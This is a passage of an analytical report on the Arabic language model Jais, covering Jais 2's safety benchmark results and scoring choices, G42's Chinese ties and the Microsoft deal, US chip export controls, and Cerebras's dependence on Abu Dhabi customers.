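Safety was a larger part of the work on Jais 2. MBZUAI's December 2025 announcement quoted Preslav Nakov, a professor there, on the model's "safety-centered design". Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* (2025) described safety rules based on regional norms of communication instead of Western assumptions. The developers generated 116,000 safety examples, 66,000 of them on regional subjects such as repression, labour migration and wars. They generated another 136,000 examples that explain why a phrase is or is not offensive.

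They tested the result on about 5,800 Arabic prompts from a benchmark by Ashraf and colleagues (2025), who were also at MBZUAI. The benchmark covers general dangers and regional subjects, and it scores the regional answers twice, once from a government's point of view and once from an opposition's. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged safe, and accuracy on AraTrust, a multiple-choice test of trustworthiness.

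| Model | General | Government view | Opposition view | AraTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais family 13B chat (2024) | 77.0 | 82.7 | 94.9 | 70.7 |
| Jais adapted 70B chat (2024) | 80.6 | 90.5 | 97.7 | 81.8 |
| Jais 2 70B | 82.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Jais 2 70B with system prompt | 88.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.3 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 |

Without the system prompt, Jais 2 70B was slightly safer than the largest model of 2024 on general questions but less safe on regional ones. Its clearest gain was on AraTrust, a multiple-choice test. The system prompt cut the average share of unsafe answers from 11.7% to 4.4%. The 2023 paper reported no measurement of this kind. However, developers who download the weights can leave the prompt out, and without it Jais 2 trailed Qwen2.5 32B on all three measures of written answers. This is disappointing because the team had modelled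 its training examples on the benchmark's categories.

The team also changed the scoring. The original benchmark scored answers to regional questions by whether the model refused. When the developers checked a sample by hand, they found that many answers marked unsafe were harmless, so they decided to accept unbiased answers too. This sensible correction applied to every model in the comparison. However, they kept another criterion, which is whether an answer on regional disputes will "confirm the country's narrative and affirm its sovereign rights". A high score from the government's point of view therefore partly measures agreement with official positions, which many people would not call safety.

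Jais 2 also improved on the first generation's weaknesses. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on a standard test of school mathematics, compared with 51.6% for the 13-billion-parameter chat model of 2024 and 93.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. On a test of following detailed instructions in Arabic, it met every requirement in 66.6% of prompts according to the report's table, or 62.9% according to its text. Qwen2.5 72B scored 67.3%.

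Training on more dialect did not give Jais 2 a general lead over 2025's large commercial models. On one set of dialect sentences translated into English and standard Arabic, Jais 2 70B had a BLEU score of 39.8, compared with 35.8 for GPT-5 and 41.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On another set, which covered translation in both directions, it scored about 13, compared with 19.2 for GPT-5.

According to Emarat Al Youm, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models and Inception42 found that their small and medium-sized Jais 3 models outperformed the open models they compared them with. Each Jais 3 model began as a finished K2 Horizon model, so this result does not show how much the Arabic training added. A comparison with K2 Horizon would be a better test.

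## G42's Chinese ties, Microsoft's investment and US chip controls

The Jais partners trained their model, which they released for free, on American computers that G42 had bought. The US government was growing uneasy about G42's Chinese partners, and the dispute that followed was about chips, data and investments more than Jais itself. It still affected which computers and foreign partners the developers could use for later models.

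### A computer in California

An American company may need an export licence to send a controlled product abroad, depending on the product, the destination and the buyer. The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips.

The US was tightening these controls when Jais was released. That week, NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed licences to sell some A100 and H100 processors to certain customers and countries, including some in the Middle East. In October 2023 BIS extended its licensing of advanced chips to several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE. Cerebras said in the *Risk Factors* section of its September 2024 share prospectus that the October rule also covered components of its machines.

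Neither change affected the training of Jais. The team had finished by 18 July, and Condor Galaxy 1 was in any case at a commercial data centre in Santa Clara, California. Cerebras ran the computer and offered it as a cloud service, so people in Abu Dhabi could use it remotely (Cerebras, 2023). Cerebras later obtained a licence to send CS-2 machines to G42 in the UAE. But every machine G42 had bought or ordered by September 2024 was in the United States or due to go there, so none needed a licence.

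The money came from Abu Dhabi, as Peddie reported in *Cerebras’ $100 million deal for AI supercomputer*. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia* (2023) put the cost at more than $100 million. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* reported that Cerebras recorded only $65.4 million of revenue from G42 in all of 2023. Either some of the payment came in a later year or the press figure was too high.

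A foreign company could rent time on a machine in California, train a model on it and download the result. It would benefit from restricted chips without needing a licence, because it never took possession of them. But an American operator can check who its customers are and cut them off, and it is subject to American courts. Cerebras stressed this advantage, saying that it operated the computer under US law, "ensuring state of the art AI systems are not used by adversary states". That promise was odd because the computer had just trained Jais, which anyone, including a Chinese military laboratory, would soon be able to download.

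In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10²⁶ operations. Training Jais took about 3 × 10²², less than a three-thousandth of that, so the reporting rule would not have covered it.

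### The allegations against G42

G42's chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. On 27 November 2023 the New York Times reported that US officials, who spoke anonymously, had pressed the company to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese firms. According to *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023), the newspaper also reported that the CIA had produced a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The officials feared that China could use G42 to obtain advanced American technology and the genetic data of US citizens. The Decoder added that the CIA's director and the US commerce secretary had led talks with the Emiratis, and that American officials had raised the possibility of sanctions.

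Two days later, Xiao told a conference that he had not finished reading the article. He said that G42 kept its American partners' data secure, but that a company loses that control once data or models reach its customers. The Americans had a similar concern and wanted to know where their technology went after G42 received it.

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 related companies on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the list, and often cannot get one. One of the 13 was the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, the research institute of the company that led Jais. Gallagher did not ask to list MBZUAI, another of the three partners behind Jais, but he wanted BIS to investigate whether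 G42 and Xiao were using their connections with the university to pass technology to China.

Gallagher relied on press reports, corporate connections and unspecified documents that his committee had reviewed. The committee's web summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accused a Chinese scientist with links to G42 of stealing research funded by the US military. In his letter, Gallagher had written only that the scientist did such research while taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme. The scientist's laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is a different body from the Beijing academy that supplied Arabic text for Jais.

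The table separates the claims by how much public support they have.

| Claim | Public basis | G42's response |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment ran in G42's data centres | A G42 executive confirmed that it used Chinese hardware | Promised to replace it |
| G42 owned shares in Chinese companies, including $100 million of TikTok's owner, ByteDance | Press reports and G42's own statements | Said in February 2024 that it had sold them |
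| G42 worked with the genetics company BGI, parts of which the US had blacklisted | Press reports and Gallagher's letter | Called partnerships with Chinese companies standard practice |
| G42 worked with China's military and intelligence services | Gallagher's letter | Denied any ties to the Chinese government |
| China used G42 to obtain American technology or data | Anonymous officials describing secret intelligence | Said it kept its partners' data secure |

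The first three claims describe business that was common among technology companies, though awkward for one that wanted restricted American chips. The last two would be far more serious, but outsiders cannot check them. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported a more specific accusation, that US intelligence officials believed China had used technology from the UAE to improve its missiles. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* (2026) names G42 as the supplier, but the intelligence behind this is also secret.

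### What G42 gave up

Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the New York Times that the company was already working with Microsoft to replace its Chinese hardware. In December 2023 Xiao promised to phase out Huawei equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," he said in an interview quoted by Confino (2023). He also had a commercial reason, since he considered Chinese companies "not leaders in this domain".

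G42 "categorically denied" links to the Chinese government, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 caught in crossfire of US-China trade war*. It said its strategy since 2022 had been to align with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with the Huawei equipment still in its data centres in late 2023. In 2022 G42 also launched a $10 billion investment fund headquartered in Shanghai, and Inception's institute helped the Beijing academy publish its Arabic dataset.

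The sale of G42's Chinese holdings was also incomplete. Xiao said in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) that G42 had already disposed of all its investments in China, and Gallagher welcomed the news. Five months later, EnterpriseAM reported that the Abu Dhabi investment firm Lunate had taken over the Shanghai fund from a G42 subsidiary. The fund still held stakes in ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Amwal Al Ghad's *Abu Dhabi’s Lunate takes over G42’s China fund* points out that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42. Xiao may have been right about the shares G42 owned directly, but the transfer left the fund's investments under the control of G42's chairman.

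### The Microsoft deal

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that Brad Smith, its president, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the companies would support a $1 billion fund for developers in the region. Bloomberg reported that G42 was giving up its Chinese stakes in return for assured access to American technology, including NVIDIA chips.

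The most unusual part was an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on security, responsible AI and compliance with trade law. Despite its name, the agreement was between Microsoft and G42, and the US and UAE governments advised on its terms. Microsoft described it as binding and detailed, but did not explain in its announcement who would inspect G42's systems or what would happen if G42 broke the rules.

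The White House mainly wanted Huawei removed. Lim (2024) reports in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser who had raised concerns about G42 with officials in Abu Dhabi, called the partnership "a positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei. The deal worked by that measure, because it gave G42 a strong reason to replace its Huawei equipment and gave an American company a seat on G42's board.

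In July 2024 the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked the administration for a classified briefing on the deal, because they thought sensitive technology needed stronger protection. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a CSIS paper by four American researchers who visited the UAE to study its AI policy, was more sympathetic. It found that the country's commitment to AI was genuine, but that Emirati officials who claimed to be "decoupling" from China in AI still wanted broader economic ties with it. The UAE's embassy in Washington had helped to arrange some of the researchers' meetings.

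Microsoft's seat on G42's board could allow it to learn of a violation sooner than a government inspector would, but Microsoft would also have a $1.5 billion investment to protect.

### Jais on Azure, and Seraj

Microsoft said Jais would be available in Azure's catalogue of AI models, which made it easier for companies to use the model without buying processors or hiring specialists. This also moved away from the idea of users running Jais on their own computers. First Abu Dhabi Bank, an early user named by MBZUAI, was also moving its data centre to Azure. G42's subsidiary Core42 was to supply software running on Azure to keep the bank's data in compliance with UAE rules.

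In July 2026 the partnership produced Seraj, an Arabic model for governments and businesses, named after an Arabic word for light. Inception42 and Microsoft built it by further training GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model from 2025, on Arabic material covering language, culture, safety and particular industries. Aletihad's *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026) contrasts this with Arabic-first models built from the ground up, the approach Inception had taken with Jais.

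Seraj is available through Compass, which Core42 calls a "sovereign AI platform". Here "sovereign" can refer only to where the system runs and who manages it, because customers cannot download and keep GPT-4.1 as they could Jais. Starting from a strong commercial model may well give a ministry better results, but neither company published test scores with the launch. Inception42 now sells a closed model, but it has not abandoned open ones and released Jais 3 three months after the launch.

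### Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi

The dependence was mutual. Cerebras's revenue figures come from its prospectuses, including the one it filed in May 2026 (Cerebras, 2026). The customer shares for the last two years come from a summary by the investment site MicroVentures.

| Period | Cerebras's revenue | Share from G42 | Share from MBZUAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 83% | not given |
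| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% | not given |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | not given |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | 62% |

Cerebras earned $70 million of its 2023 revenue in the second half of the year, after Condor Galaxy 1 opened. G42's purchases fell by about half in 2025, from roughly $247 million to $122 million, but MBZUAI spent about $316 million. Together they still supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue. According to Gallagher's letter, Xiao also held a leadership position at MBZUAI, so the two customers were not fully independent of each other.

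G42 was also an investor in Cerebras, and its plan to buy more shares delayed Cerebras's stock-market listing. The two companies had notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that can block foreign purchases on security grounds. The purchase was eventually free to go ahead, but accounts differ on why. The Senate Democrats say that the committee approved it on 31 March 2025. According to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, G42 switched to shares without voting rights, which made approval unnecessary.

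Cerebras still withdrew its plans for a listing in October 2025, after raising $1.1 billion privately. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) noted that by December G42 was no longer on the company's list of investors. Cerebras went public in May 2026, selling $5.55 billion of shares. By then it had a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion over several years, about 40 times its 2025 revenue. If OpenAI fulfills the contract, Abu Dhabi will matter much less to Cerebras than it did when the two trained Jais.

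### The chip rules since 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion" rule that put countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy unlimited chips, countries such as China could buy none, and the UAE, in the middle tier, could buy a limited number. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but it exempted published weights like those of Jais. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

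The withdrawal removed the planned caps, but exports still needed a licence. That same week the US and the UAE announced a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the sale of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips to G42, about a third of the company's annual allocation under that agreement. By February 2026 G42 was taking part in Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain, and had written its own framework for protecting American chips. The Senate Democrats object that this allows a company once under suspicion to help set the standards for its own purchases.

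Critics also suggest a corrupt motive. In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing gives critics a fair reason to ask whether officials weighed the security risks impartially, but it does not prove that the investment influenced the chip decisions. The Biden administration had also used American technology to draw the UAE away from Huawei.

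In late 2026, G42 could obtain many more chips than in 2023, but it still needed US government permission to import the best ones into the UAE. Jais 3's developers still relied on American processors.

### The hardware test of sovereignty

Jais was not sovereign in its hardware, because the US government could have stopped G42 from using Condor Galaxy 1 or importing a replacement. The same objection applies to K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI called "fully sovereign", since Cerebras was a partner in that model too.

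In September 2026, Saudi Arabia chose the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic model while also pursuing partnerships with American firms, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). Xiao had said G42 could not maintain this kind of balance.

Nobody can take back open weights once people have downloaded them, which is the best reply to the hardware objection. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, and at two bytes per parameter Jais takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end graphics processor of 2023. A hospital in Abu Dhabi could therefore keep using Jais even if Washington stopped all chip exports. It could not count on keeping access to Seraj or to the copy of Jais on Azure.

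This protects the model a country already has, but not its ability to train the next one. Language models age quickly, and by late 2025 the older Jais models trailed general multilingual ones in Arabic. A UAE ministry could also download any other open model, including Alibaba's Qwen3, and keep it just as securely. By building Jais themselves, the Emirati institutions gained control over its data and design, and a team that knew how to build another model if it could get the chips.
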